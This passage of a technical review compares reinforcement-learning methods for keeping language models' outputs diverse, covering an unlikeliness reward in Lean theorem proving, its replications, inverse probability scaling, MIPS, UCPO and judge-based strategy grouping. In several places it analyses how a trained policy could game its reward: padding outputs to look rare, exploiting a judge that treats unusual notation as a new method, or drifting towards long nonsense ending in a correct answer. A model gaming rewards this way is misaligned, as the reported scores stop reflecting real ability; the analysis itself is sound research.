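They did not test this explanation by counting how many proofs reached the clipping limit. The explanation also depends on how the software applies clipping. Their formula clips the probability ratio of a complete output, but Kruszewski and colleagues give the PPO objective with a separate ratio for every token and describe GRPO as using the same clipping strategy. Clipping each token separately could reverse the effect. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the 20% limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, so the unusual steps of a proof would stop gaining first.

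Extra passes may help mainly because the policy learns more from each batch, a simpler explanation that also fits the measurements. With two or three passes, correct proofs that were already likely still gained probability more often than unlikely ones, so the rank bias remained. But correct proofs at all ranks gained probability more often than before, which was enough to raise the probability of many rare ones.

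Extra passes make each training step longer. On four NVIDIA L40S graphics processors, generating and checking 32 attempts at each of 16 theorems took about 120 seconds. Each pass then added about 70 seconds, so a training step took about 190 seconds with one pass and 330 with three. Training became unstable at four passes. He and colleagues therefore prefer the unlikeliness reward as a more direct remedy that takes less compute.

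The benefit of extra passes may not carry over to other settings. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared one, two and four gradient steps per batch and found that more steps made the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, collapse faster and lowered its test scores. Some of those runs took the additional steps by splitting the batch into smaller parts, but reusing the same samples also hurt. He and colleagues instead found that sample diversity rose with every additional pass until training became unstable. However, all their multi-pass runs used a strong KL penalty, so they can't say whether extra passes would have preserved diversity with the weaker default penalty.

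### What the changes achieved in Lean

The first measure of success used by He and colleagues was the number of theorems solved during training. Each of the 9,600 training theorems appeared once and counted as solved if at least one of its 32 sampled proofs was valid. The policy had not yet trained on a theorem when it wrote those proofs, so the count measures performance on new problems, averaged over training. For comparison, they also sampled 32 proofs per theorem from the starting model without updating it.

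| Training method | Passes per batch | KL coefficient | Unlikeliness reward | Theorems solved | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no updates | – | – | – | 7,707 | – |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | No | 7,860 | 153 |
| Two passes | 2 | 0.10 | No | 8,008 | 301 |
| Three passes | 3 | 0.10 | No | 8,006 | 299 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 1 | 0.10 | Yes | 8,023 | 316 |
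| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 2 | 0.10 | Yes | 8,065 | 358 |

The best variant more than doubled the gain from default GRPO, but it combined the bonus with a second pass and a KL coefficient five times as large. The run with two passes and no bonus is a better comparison because it has the same KL coefficient. Against that run, the bonus added 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the training set. With the bonus in place, going from one pass to two added 42 theorems, and a third pass added none. He et al. report only one count for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of differences this small is due to chance.

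With one pass, the run with the unlikeliness reward solved 163 more theorems than default GRPO and slightly more than either run that used extra passes alone, without the additional 70 seconds per step. This is the table's best evidence for choosing the bonus over extra passes, although part of the 163-theorem gain may come from the stronger KL penalty. The table has no run with one pass, the stronger penalty and no bonus.

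The second measure, pass@N on the 200 held-out theorems for N up to 512, did include a run with the stronger penalty alone. That run only stopped the decline at large N. Adding the unlikeliness reward substantially improved results at large N, with a small loss at N = 1 and N = 2, so the stronger penalty can't account for the whole gain on the held-out theorems. Extra passes without the unlikeliness reward also improved results at large N. No run combined the unlikeliness reward with the default penalty, so the experiments don't show whether the reward would work without the stronger one.

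The error bars on these results reflect only the randomness of sampling from one trained model. He et al. drew 512 proofs per theorem from each model, split them into equal blocks, and used the standard deviation across blocks for the error bars. There are 16 blocks for pass@32, four for pass@128 and only one for pass@512. A second training run might produce a different model. Each of the 200 theorems is worth half a percentage point, and another set of theorems might favour a different method.

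The unlikeliness reward changed which correct proofs gained probability. Under plain GRPO, likely proofs became more probable more often than rare ones did. The run that combined the reward with two passes reversed this pattern. In the toy problem, the reward roughly equalised the two rates. The reversal in Lean is a large effect for a reward that discounts the likeliest correct proof by only a quarter, although the extra pass and the stronger KL penalty may have contributed.

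He and colleagues also counted the unique proofs in each training step. The number fell throughout training in the other runs, but in the run with the bonus and two passes it fell at first and later recovered. They suggest that the method corrects itself, because the formula uses ranks under the current policy. A proof that comes to dominate its group loses part of its reward, and rarer correct proofs can become more common again. That would explain the delay, since the discount has the most effect after the policy has started to narrow. The count doesn't measure how different the proofs were, though, and two unique proofs may use the same method with different wording.

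### Comparison with DeepSeek's own trained model

In their final experiment, He and colleagues used the unlikeliness reward with two passes to train the same starting model on 11,000 theorems. This set was larger and harder than their earlier one and came from the collection that had supplied most of it. They compared the result with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained from the same model with plain GRPO. The table gives the percentage of theorems solved, with the standard deviation across blocks of samples.

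| Model | miniF2F-test, pass@32 | miniF2F-test, pass@128 | Held-out theorems, pass@32 | Held-out theorems, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.9 | 83.1 ± 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.9 | 87.5 ± 0.7 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 50.6 ± 0.5 | 84.3 ± 0.9 | 88.8 ± 0.9 |

Both trained models clearly beat the starting model on the held-out theorems and beat it by smaller margins on miniF2F-test. The two trained models differ little from each other. DeepSeek's model is ahead by 0.4 to 0.6 points in three of the four columns. The model with the unlikeliness reward is ahead by 1.3 points at pass@128 on the held-out theorems, or two or three theorems out of 200. A rarity bonus should help most there, because these theorems come from the same source as most of the training theorems and 128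 is the larger sample size, but the lead is too small to establish an advantage.

He and colleagues claim only that their model is competitive with DeepSeek's and that their training pipeline is fully open. The comparison can't measure the effect of the bonus because the training differed in other ways. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers trained on about 4,500 theorems, chosen because the starting model could prove them with moderate success. They used a KL coefficient of 0.02, allowed proofs of up to 2,048 tokens and set the learning rate, which scales each gradient step, to 5 × 10⁻⁶. He and colleagues found that learning rate unstable on their own data and reduced it to 1 × 10⁻⁶. A run of plain GRPO on the same 11,000 theorems would have isolated the effect of their changes, but they don't report one.

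DeepSeek's result also complicates the case for the bonus, because plain GRPO with a weak KL penalty reached almost the same scores at N = 128 on both test sets. The choice of theorems may partly explain this. When a policy has moderate success on a theorem, its groups usually contain several correct and several wrong proofs, so most groups provide a training signal. Selecting such theorems could bring some of the benefit that He and colleagues sought from changing the reward, though neither paper tests this.

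Their experiments in Lean also cover a narrow range of conditions. All of them started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the main runs made a single pass through the training theorems. The researchers capped outputs at 512 tokens, and more than 99.5% of the samples were shorter than that. Models that reason at length before answering may write many thousands of tokens, with plans, false starts and corrections. He and colleagues call GRPO's behavior in that setting an open question, because it may differ when correct outputs vary so much more. Likelihood ranks may also be less meaningful there, since differences in length or wording could give two outputs with the same solution very different probabilities.

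## Independent tests of the likelihood-rank bonus

Two other research groups have published results for the unlikeliness reward, each using it as a baseline for its own method. Kruszewski and colleagues found that in Lean it raised single-attempt accuracy and preserved the starting model's coverage without extending it. Li and colleagues tested it on natural-language mathematics and found that it made two small models less accurate than before training.

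Both groups copied the original rank coefficient, β_rank = 0.25, but changed most of the other settings:

| Setting | He and colleagues | Kruszewski and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 0.5 and 1.5 billion |
| Verifier | Lean | Lean | Known final answer |
| Group size | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| KL coefficient | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
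| Token limit | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Training | One pass through 9,600 theorems | 200 steps of 16 theorems | 3 or 5 passes through 7,500 problems |

### In Lean, coverage held but did not grow

Kruszewski's group used the same starting model as the original experiments and about 10,000 theorems from the same collection, holding out 200 for testing. They sampled 256 proof attempts for each held-out theorem, so pass@256 is the share of those theorems with at least one valid proof.

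The next table includes two other training methods for comparison. ReMax replaces the group's average reward with the reward of the output the model writes by always picking the most likely token. Pass@k training rewards a group for containing at least one correct output. The last column gives the Shannon entropy of the *tactics* in the sampled proofs. Tactics are the commands that turn a proof goal into simpler ones, and the entropy is higher when the model spreads its choices over more of them.

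| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Theorems solved, of 200 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 | 2.81 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 | 2.67 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 169 | 1.86 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 | 2.84 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 | 2.13 |

At 256 attempts, the model trained with plain GRPO proved 11 fewer theorems than the starting model. With the unlikeliness reward, it proved only one fewer and kept most of GRPO's gain at a single attempt. He and colleagues also saw a slightly lower pass@1 than with plain GRPO, but they reported substantial gains over the starting model at large N. The new result supports the claim that the bonus prevents a loss of coverage, but not that it adds coverage.

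The original evidence counted unique proofs but didn't measure how much they differed, which the tactic entropies help show. The starting model's entropy of 2.81 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 17 tactics, compared with about 5 for the GRPO model (1.64) and about 8 for the model trained with the bonus (2.13). The model trained with the bonus therefore used a wider range of tactics than the GRPO model, but only about half the range of the starting model.

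The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the bonus, because the runs also differed in group size and KL penalty. Both runs used 512 outputs per training step, but GRPO made four attempts at each of 128 theorems, while the bonus run made 32 attempts at each of 16. A larger group is more likely to include a rare proof. In the earlier example, where half of all outputs are correct and 2% belong to a rare correct set, the chance that a group changes the policy without including an output from the rare set is about 0.81 for groups of four and 0.52 for groups of 32. The bonus run also had a weak KL penalty, which the GRPO run lacked.

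Group size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the original GRPO run lost coverage with groups of 32 and a KL coefficient of 0.02, twenty times that of this bonus run. But the original run went through all 9,600 theorems, while 200 steps of 16 theorems cover only 3,200. Pass@1 had risen by 12.4 points by then, so the policy had certainly changed, but coverage might have declined later. ReMax, which has no rarity bonus, ended only three theorems behind, and each method has only one reported run.

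Several differences could explain why coverage didn't grow as it had in the original experiments. The new run used a much weaker KL penalty and a third as many theorems. He et al. also got their best results with two passes over each batch, and the new paper does not report how many passes its bonus run used. The longer token limit is an unlikely cause because over 99.5% of the original samples fitted within 512 tokens.

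By default, Kruszewski's group also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, the bonus has no effect on the advantage of a group's only correct proof. Without it, that proof's advantage in a group of 32 is 0.73 if it is the most likely output and 0.96 if it is the least likely. If the bonus run followed this default, it gave rare proofs of the hardest theorems a larger advantage, and coverage still did not increase.

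### In natural-language mathematics, accuracy fell

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH training set, a collection of competition problems. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and averaged the scores:

| Method | 0.5B, pass@1 (%) | 0.5B, pass@8 (%) | 1.5B, pass@1 (%) | 1.5B, pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
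| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 16.4 | 40.9 | 23.8 | 56.5 |

The unlikeliness reward did worse than GRPO in 23 of the 24 individual comparisons. The exception was pass@8 for the larger model on GSM8K, where it scored 92.0% and GRPO scored 91.1%.

Training made the larger model much less reliable on a single attempt but barely changed the share of problems it could solve within eight. On GSM8K, its pass@1 fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, while its pass@8 fell only from 92.3% to 92.0%. On MATH-500, pass@1 fell from 50.6% to 34.2% and pass@8 only from 76.0% to 75.2%.

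The experiment stopped at k = 8, so the model trained with the bonus might have overtaken the others with hundreds of samples. Even then, the result would conflict with the original one. In Lean, the original bonus did slightly worse than GRPO at N = 1 and 2 and better at larger N, so a similar effect in natural-language mathematics should have been visible by k = 8.

The result should be discounted somewhat because Li and colleagues calculated pass@1 from a single sample per problem and report one score per setting. They also took each method's settings from its original paper instead of tuning them for these models. Other diversity methods also did badly with the smaller model. R1-Zero-Div, which rewards high entropy on correct outputs, fell to 5.3% at pass@1, and DQO, which rewards outputs that differ from the rest of their group, fell to 14.7%. This suggests that the smaller model was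 easy to destabilise. With the larger model, however, R1-Zero-Div beat GRPO at pass@1, 38.5% to 37.9%, while the unlikeliness reward scored about 13 points below the starting model, a drop too large to plausibly be sampling noise.

### What might have gone wrong

The weak KL penalty is an obvious possible cause of the collapse. He and colleagues always combined the bonus with a coefficient of 0.10, while Li and colleagues copied the bonus but used a coefficient of 0.001. The Lean replication used the same small coefficient and didn't collapse, so the weak penalty can't have caused the collapse by itself. It could still have made some other fault more damaging.

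One possible fault is the handling of groups in which every output is correct. The original trainer discards such groups before it applies the bonus, but Li and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. If it kept them, only the bonus would make their rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those differences. In a group of eight correct outputs, the rewards run from 0.75 for the most likely to about 0.97 for the least likely. Their standard deviation is only 0.07, so the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53, compared with +1 and −1 for a group of four correct and four wrong outputs under plain GRPO.

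The update would then push the policy away from its most reliable correct answers about as hard as it normally pushes the policy away from errors. A smaller β_rank wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. All-correct groups are common on easy problems. If the policy solves a problem in 90% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct. In mixed groups of eight, a correct output's advantage can fall only to about −0.04, so keeping or discarding the all-correct groups makes a large difference.

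This explanation fits the scores well because it predicts a large drop in pass@1 and a small one in pass@8. It is a hypothesis based on the formula, and no one has published a run that tests it.

The bonus's effect may also depend on the verifier. Unlike Lean, a verifier that checks only the final answer can accept faulty reasoning. A bonus for unusual outputs could reinforce such reasoning, which would fail on other problems.

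### Length can pass for rarity

A fourth possible cause is that the unlikeliness reward favored long outputs, because an output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and usually falls as the output gets longer.

Suppose that two correct outputs use the same method and have the same average token probability, 0.9 as a geometric mean. One has 200 tokens and the other 2,000:

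| Length | Average token probability | Probability of the complete output |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.9 | 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.9²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹² |

The longer output ranks as much rarer even though its tokens are no less likely. To rank equally with the shorter one, it would need an average token probability of about 0.99. In a group of eight correct and incorrect outputs, moving a correct output from the most likely rank to the least likely raises its reward by 29%. A model could therefore get a higher reward by restating the problem, repeating a calculation or checking its answer twice, without finding a new method.

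With a limit of 1,024 tokens, such a habit could soon lower accuracy, because an output that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit. Some attempts would still finish within the limit, so pass@8 would fall less than pass@1. The Lean model had more room, since almost all its proofs were under 512 tokens at the start.

This experiment offers only indirect evidence on padding. Li and colleagues measured what share of the equations in a model's outputs were distinct. For the larger model, this share was 0.48 before training, 0.40 after GRPO and 0.29 after training with the unlikeliness reward. The average distance between the outputs' embeddings also fell under GRPO, from 0.076 to 0.055, but rose to 0.098 with the unlikeliness reward. The same pattern appeared among correct outputs alone. The reward thus seems to have produced outputs that differed more in wording or content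 while repeating more of the same equations, as padding would. But eight short solutions that all use the same equations would also have a low share of distinct ones. Output lengths would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report them.

A drift towards longer outputs might also move a model away from its better answers. *PiCSAR* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing among sampled solutions, found that correct solutions were mostly short and highly probable, and that accuracy fell as length increased. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, though, so this correlation doesn't show that length itself causes errors.

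One remedy is to rank outputs by their average log-probability per token, which would make the two outputs in the example tie. But this could bias the ranking in the opposite direction. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that models give higher probabilities to tokens near the end of a response than to those near the beginning, so longer responses have higher average log-probabilities. The bonus would then tend to favour short solutions, because they would rank as rarer than long ones.

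*LBR* (2026) reports a similar overcorrection in systems that recommend products by scoring the text of their names. Summed log-probabilities favoured short names. Dividing the sum by a power of the length could shift recommendations towards long names, because these often contain more easily predicted tokens. Recommendation accuracy was often best when the correction was close to zero, which left much of the original bias in place. Product names are much shorter than mathematical solutions, so the best correction may differ for the unlikeliness reward.

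No published study appears to have tested the unlikeliness reward with length-normalised ranks, so the length explanation remains a hypothesis. Three more runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment could distinguish between the main explanations. One would discard groups whose outputs are all correct, another would rank outputs by average log-probability, and the third would raise the token limit. If padding is the cause, solutions should grow longer during training, and the higher limit should recover part of the lost accuracy. If all-correct groups are the cause, discarding them should restore pass@1 even with the original ranking and limit.

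## Counting repeated answers or strategies

Wording can make an ordinary solution look rare, just as length can. Suppose a proof uses ten names and the policy picks each from five equally likely options. The proof then has nearly ten million versions (5¹⁰), each about ten million times less likely than the proof as a whole. A bonus based on the probability of the text treats every version as a rare solution.

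Some researchers measure rarity by how often the same answer or approach appears in the group, which requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as an example. Two students who apply the quadratic formula use the same method, even though one writes out every step and the other simplifies at once. A third student who factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 uses a different method. All three reach the same final answer, so a rule that compares only final answers would count their solutions as the same.

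### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling (IPS) as a remedy for collapse. IPS divides each output's reward by the probability of its *outcome*. An outcome is the finished product, such as a molecule or a diagram, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

In the softmax model from earlier, the policy gives outcome i a probability pᵢ and its reward is rᵢ. The scaled reward is rᵢ/pᵢ. Its average over the policy's samples is the sum of pᵢ · rᵢ/pᵢ, which is just R, the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. The advantage of outcome i is therefore rᵢ/pᵢ − R. Gradient ascent multiplies this by pᵢ, as it does with ordinary rewards, so the score changes at the rate

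dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢR

The probabilities stop changing when pᵢ = rᵢ/R, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the probabilities converge to this point. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, all correct outcomes end up equally likely and wrong ones end up with probability zero.

The earlier three-answer example shows the difference:

| Steps taken | Common answer, ordinary reward | Rare answer, ordinary reward | Common answer, IPS | Rare answer, IPS |
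|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.053 | 0.615 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.052 | 0.518 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.049 | 0.465 | 0.430 |

IPS also reaches a higher total accuracy by the third step, but partly because division makes the rewards larger, which makes each update larger.

Under IPS, the expected scaled reward equals R for every policy that gives each outcome nonzero probability, so there is nothing to maximise. Training changes the policy only because the algorithm treats the divisor pᵢ as a constant when it computes the gradient. IPS is therefore better understood as an update rule with a useful fixed point than as a new objective.

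pᵢ is unknown in practice, so the trainer uses the outcome's share of the group instead. In a group of eight with five copies of a common correct answer, one rare correct answer and two wrong ones, each copy of the common answer gets a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6, the rare answer gets 1/(1/8) = 8, and the wrong answers get 0. The average is 2, so the common answer becomes less likely even though the verifier accepted it. In general, the average scaled reward equals the number of different correct outcomes in the group. When there are two, any outcome that fills more than half of the group becomes less likely. This is intended, because the target gives each correct outcome half of the probability.

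Whether IPS has any effect depends on how the outcome is defined. Most contest problems have one correct final answer, so if the outcome is the final answer, every correct output in the group has the same share and gets the same scaled reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then restores the original advantages. If the outcome is the complete text, every output is usually unique, so each has a share of 1/G and the scaling cancels again. IPS differs from plain GRPO only when the definition is finer than the final answer but coarser than the complete text, so that some correct outputs match and others don't.

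### Results where a program can decide what matches

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have several correct answers, all of which a program can list. In one task, the model proposes causal graphs of four variables that fit three experimental observations. In another, it reconstructs stacks of blocks on a three-by-three grid from a top view. In the third, it writes logical expressions in two variables that fit partial data. The program converts answers to a standard form before comparing them, so "x and y" counts as the same expression as "y and x".

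They trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and measured the *recovery rate*, the share of all correct answers that appear in the trained model's samples. FlowRL, the other baseline, also tries to match probabilities to rewards.

| Method | Causal graphs (%) | Block structures (%) | Logical expressions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
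| GRPO with IPS | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are averages over five random seeds, and the differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the recovery is new and how much IPS preserved from that model.

The result for causal graphs also depends heavily on the group size and on a floor on the estimated frequency that prevents extreme rewards. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of these settings, and the 43.9% comes from the best one, with groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2. Doubling the group size with the same floor reduced recovery to 25.6%. Groups of four gave 17.6%, barely above GRPO. With the best settings, answers that appear once, twice or three times in a group all get the same bonus, because their shares are all below the floor. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding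 the dominant answer less, and distinguishing degrees of rarity may matter little.

The second application was drug design. A model with about 5 million parameters wrote molecules as text, and a program scored them for predicted binding to a coronavirus protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. The baseline was REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for this task. With 10,000 evaluations, IPS found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80 and REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, IPS found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. A harder version allowed only certain reactions and 5,000 evaluations. In that version, IPS found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found about one.

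These results are weaker evidence for counting than they appear. IPS replaced REINVENT's whole update with GRPO's, and the experiments did not include GRPO without the scaling. If nearly all 64 molecules in each batch were different, their frequencies were nearly equal and the scaling did little, so some of the gain may have come from GRPO itself.

IPS can keep several outcomes without keeping many ways to reach each one. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally good goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO soon went only to the goal with more paths. IPS kept visiting both, but settled on a few paths to each. In a mathematics problem, where the path is the solution method and the goal is the answer, this would preserve a variety of answers instead of the more useful variety of methods.

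### Outcomes too rare to count

An outcome that appears once in a group of G has an estimated probability of 1/G, whatever its true probability. An outcome with probability 1/512 almost always appears only once in the groups of 32 that contain it. Its estimated probability is then 1/32, which is 16 times too high. A one-in-a-million outcome that appears once gets the same estimate and the same bonus. Larger groups help, but they take more compute, and the number of possible outcomes is usually unknown.

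Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, estimate the probability without waiting for repeats. Their method, marginal inverse probability scaling, is for models that build an outcome step by step and can reach it by several routes. The policy already gives the probability of the route it took. A second model learns to work backwards from the outcome and predicts how likely that route was among all routes to it. Then

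P(outcome) = P(route) / P(route, given the outcome)

Suppose the policy takes a route to some outcome with probability 0.002, and the second model estimates that one in 35 visits to that outcome uses this route. The outcome's estimated probability is then 0.002 × 35 = 0.07. One visit is enough for this estimate if the second model is accurate. The second model learns from the routes the policy samples during training.

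The experiments tested this on grids with 16 to 262,144 possible outcomes and groups of 16 to 2,048. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's distribution and the ideal one, where 0 is a perfect match. On the smallest grid, with groups of 256, counting and MIPS matched the ideal almost perfectly. On a grid with 4,096 outcomes and groups of 32, the divergence was 0.58 for plain GRPO, 0.54 for counting and 0.007 for MIPS. Increasing the group size to 2,048 lowered the divergence for counting only to 0.20.

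They also removed the second model and divided each reward by the probability of the route alone. The match was no better than with plain GRPO in any of the four configurations they tested, and it was clearly worse in some. This is because the rule pushes the policy towards making all routes equally likely, so an outcome with many routes gets more probability than an equally good one with few. The same error occurs in text if a bonus makes every wording equally likely, because a method with a thousand wordings then gets a thousand times the probability of a method with only one.

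In a molecule task, the researchers drew 50,000 samples from each trained policy and counted groups of clearly different, high-scoring molecules. MIPS found 70 such groups, and RGFN, a method designed for sampling molecules, found 18. GRPO and counting found none: GRPO's policy produced essentially a single molecule, and the policy trained with counting produced about 17. In this task at least, counting was almost useless because there were too many possible outcomes for them to repeat.

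Diversity lowered average quality here. The mean score of all MIPS samples was 4.47, compared with 6.54 for GRPO's one molecule. When rewards are graded, a target proportional to reward gives a lot of probability to mediocre outcomes because there are many of them. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 avoids this problem, but MIPS assumes that every outcome has a positive reward, so it would need some adjustment to handle wrong outputs. Sandhu and colleagues did not test it on language models. Applying it to mathematics would require a way to identify a solution's method and a model that estimates the probability of the complete solution text given only that method.

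### Equal shares for correct outputs

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the goal of equal shares directly into the objective. Their method, UCPO, maximises

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Here Z is the total probability of all correct outputs, q is how the policy divides this probability among them, and u is an equal division. The coefficient τ sets the weight given to dividing the probability equally. The best policy produces only correct outputs, each with the same probability.

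In the three-answer example, τ = 0 raises the common correct answer's score by 0.49 and the rare one's by 0.06. With τ = 0.5, the increases are 0.29 and 0.26, so the gap between their scores grows much more slowly, and a larger τ would close it.

Lochab and colleagues argue that equal shares make a policy more robust. Suppose a change disables a few correct outputs, and an adversary chooses which ones. If there are four correct outputs, a policy that puts 70% of its probability on one of them can lose that 70% when a single output is disabled, whereas a policy with equal shares loses only 25%. On a new problem, however, failures usually affect a whole method, in all its wordings, so the argument supports equal shares among methods more strongly than equal shares among texts.

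In their theoretical account of collapse, Lochab and colleagues treat each output as a cluster of solutions with the same strategy. The training algorithm has no clusters. It takes the n correct outputs in a group and gives output i the weight

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/π over the correct outputs)

where πᵢ is the probability of the output's text. Its advantage is n · wᵢ times the usual one. The total advantage of the correct outputs stays the same, and wrong outputs keep their usual penalty.

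UCPO is therefore closer to likelihood ranking than to counting. If the code follows the formula literally, nearly all of the second term goes to the least likely correct output, because these probabilities differ so widely. With four correct outputs and τ = 0.2, that output gets 1.6 times the usual advantage and the other three get 0.8 times. A solution can be the least likely, and so get the larger advantage, just because it is long.

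The stated optimum, a policy that makes all accepted outputs equally likely, is also strange if outputs are texts. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts any text that ends with the right number, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The optimal policy would therefore mostly write long nonsense followed by the correct answer. UCPO can reweight only texts that the policy samples, and the tested models showed no sign of approaching this optimum. But Lochab and colleagues trained without a KL penalty to the starting model, so nothing in the objective rules out such a policy.

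They trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 (%) | UCPO, pass@1 (%) | GRPO, pass@64 (%) | Best other method, pass@64 (%) | UCPO, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 72.4 | 73.2 |

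UCPO's gains over GRPO at pass@64 are 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points on the three models, but its gains over the best of five other diversity methods are only 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 points. Two of the five benchmarks are single years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems each. For Qwen2.5-7B, solving six more AIME problems accounts for about four of the 4.8 points. UCPO beat GRPO on all three models, so a real gain over GRPO is plausible, but the results don't establish that UCPO is better than the other methods.

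Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. On AIME, this share rose from 0.150 with GRPO to 0.218 with UCPO. The increase might reflect new solution methods, but writing out extra steps of the quadratic formula would also add unique equations.

### Letting a judge group the strategies

Hu and colleagues use a language model to decide which solutions share a strategy. For each training problem, the policy writes eight solutions, and a larger model from the same family reads them together. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judges the solutions of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's instructions are to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct and to ignore differences in smaller steps. Further model calls convert the judge's written explanation into a list of group labels. The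 verifier alone determines whether each solution is correct.

If fᵢ outputs share the strategy of output i, its advantage becomes

Aᵢ = (1 / fᵢ^α) · (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. The weight multiplies the advantage after GRPO has subtracted the average reward, so a correct output never gets a negative advantage. The count fᵢ includes wrong outputs.

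To see what the judge contributes, take eight attempts at the quadratic equation above. Seven use the formula, and four of those are correct. The eighth factors the equation correctly. With α = 1, the advantages are:

| Output | GRPO | Judge groups correctly | Judge puts all eight together | Judge takes one reworded solution for a new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, correct | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
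| Formula, correct, reworded | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Formula, correct, each of the other three | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Formula, wrong, each of three | −1.29 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

A judge that overlooks the factoring removes the bonus and leaves a weaker version of GRPO. Splitting a common method into several groups is worse, because a rewording then receives the same bonus as a new method. Occasional mistakes may average out, but the policy could exploit a consistent one, such as treating unusual notation as a new strategy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong groupings can distort the bonus, but they don't report how often the judge makes them or how they affect training.

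When α = 1, the advantages of all the outputs that use one strategy add up to that strategy's success rate minus the group's, divided by the standard deviation, however many outputs use it. This removes the extra weight that a common strategy gets from its frequency, much as IPS does for outcomes. But even with a perfect judge, a rare strategy gets a negative total advantage if it fails more often than the group average. If the factoring attempt had been wrong, it would have received the full penalty, while each failed use of the formula received a seventh of it. The bonus therefore favours rare strategies that are already reliable and does little to protect unusual methods that work only occasionally.

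### What strategy grouping achieved

Hu and colleagues trained models on mathematics, physics and medical diagnosis and tested them with up to 256 samples per problem. They report the area under the pass@k curve, which is close to the average of pass@k over all k up to a limit. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 256. HLE is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions:

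| Method | AIME | HLE mathematics | Olympiad physics | Medical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
| GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| Strategy grouping | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

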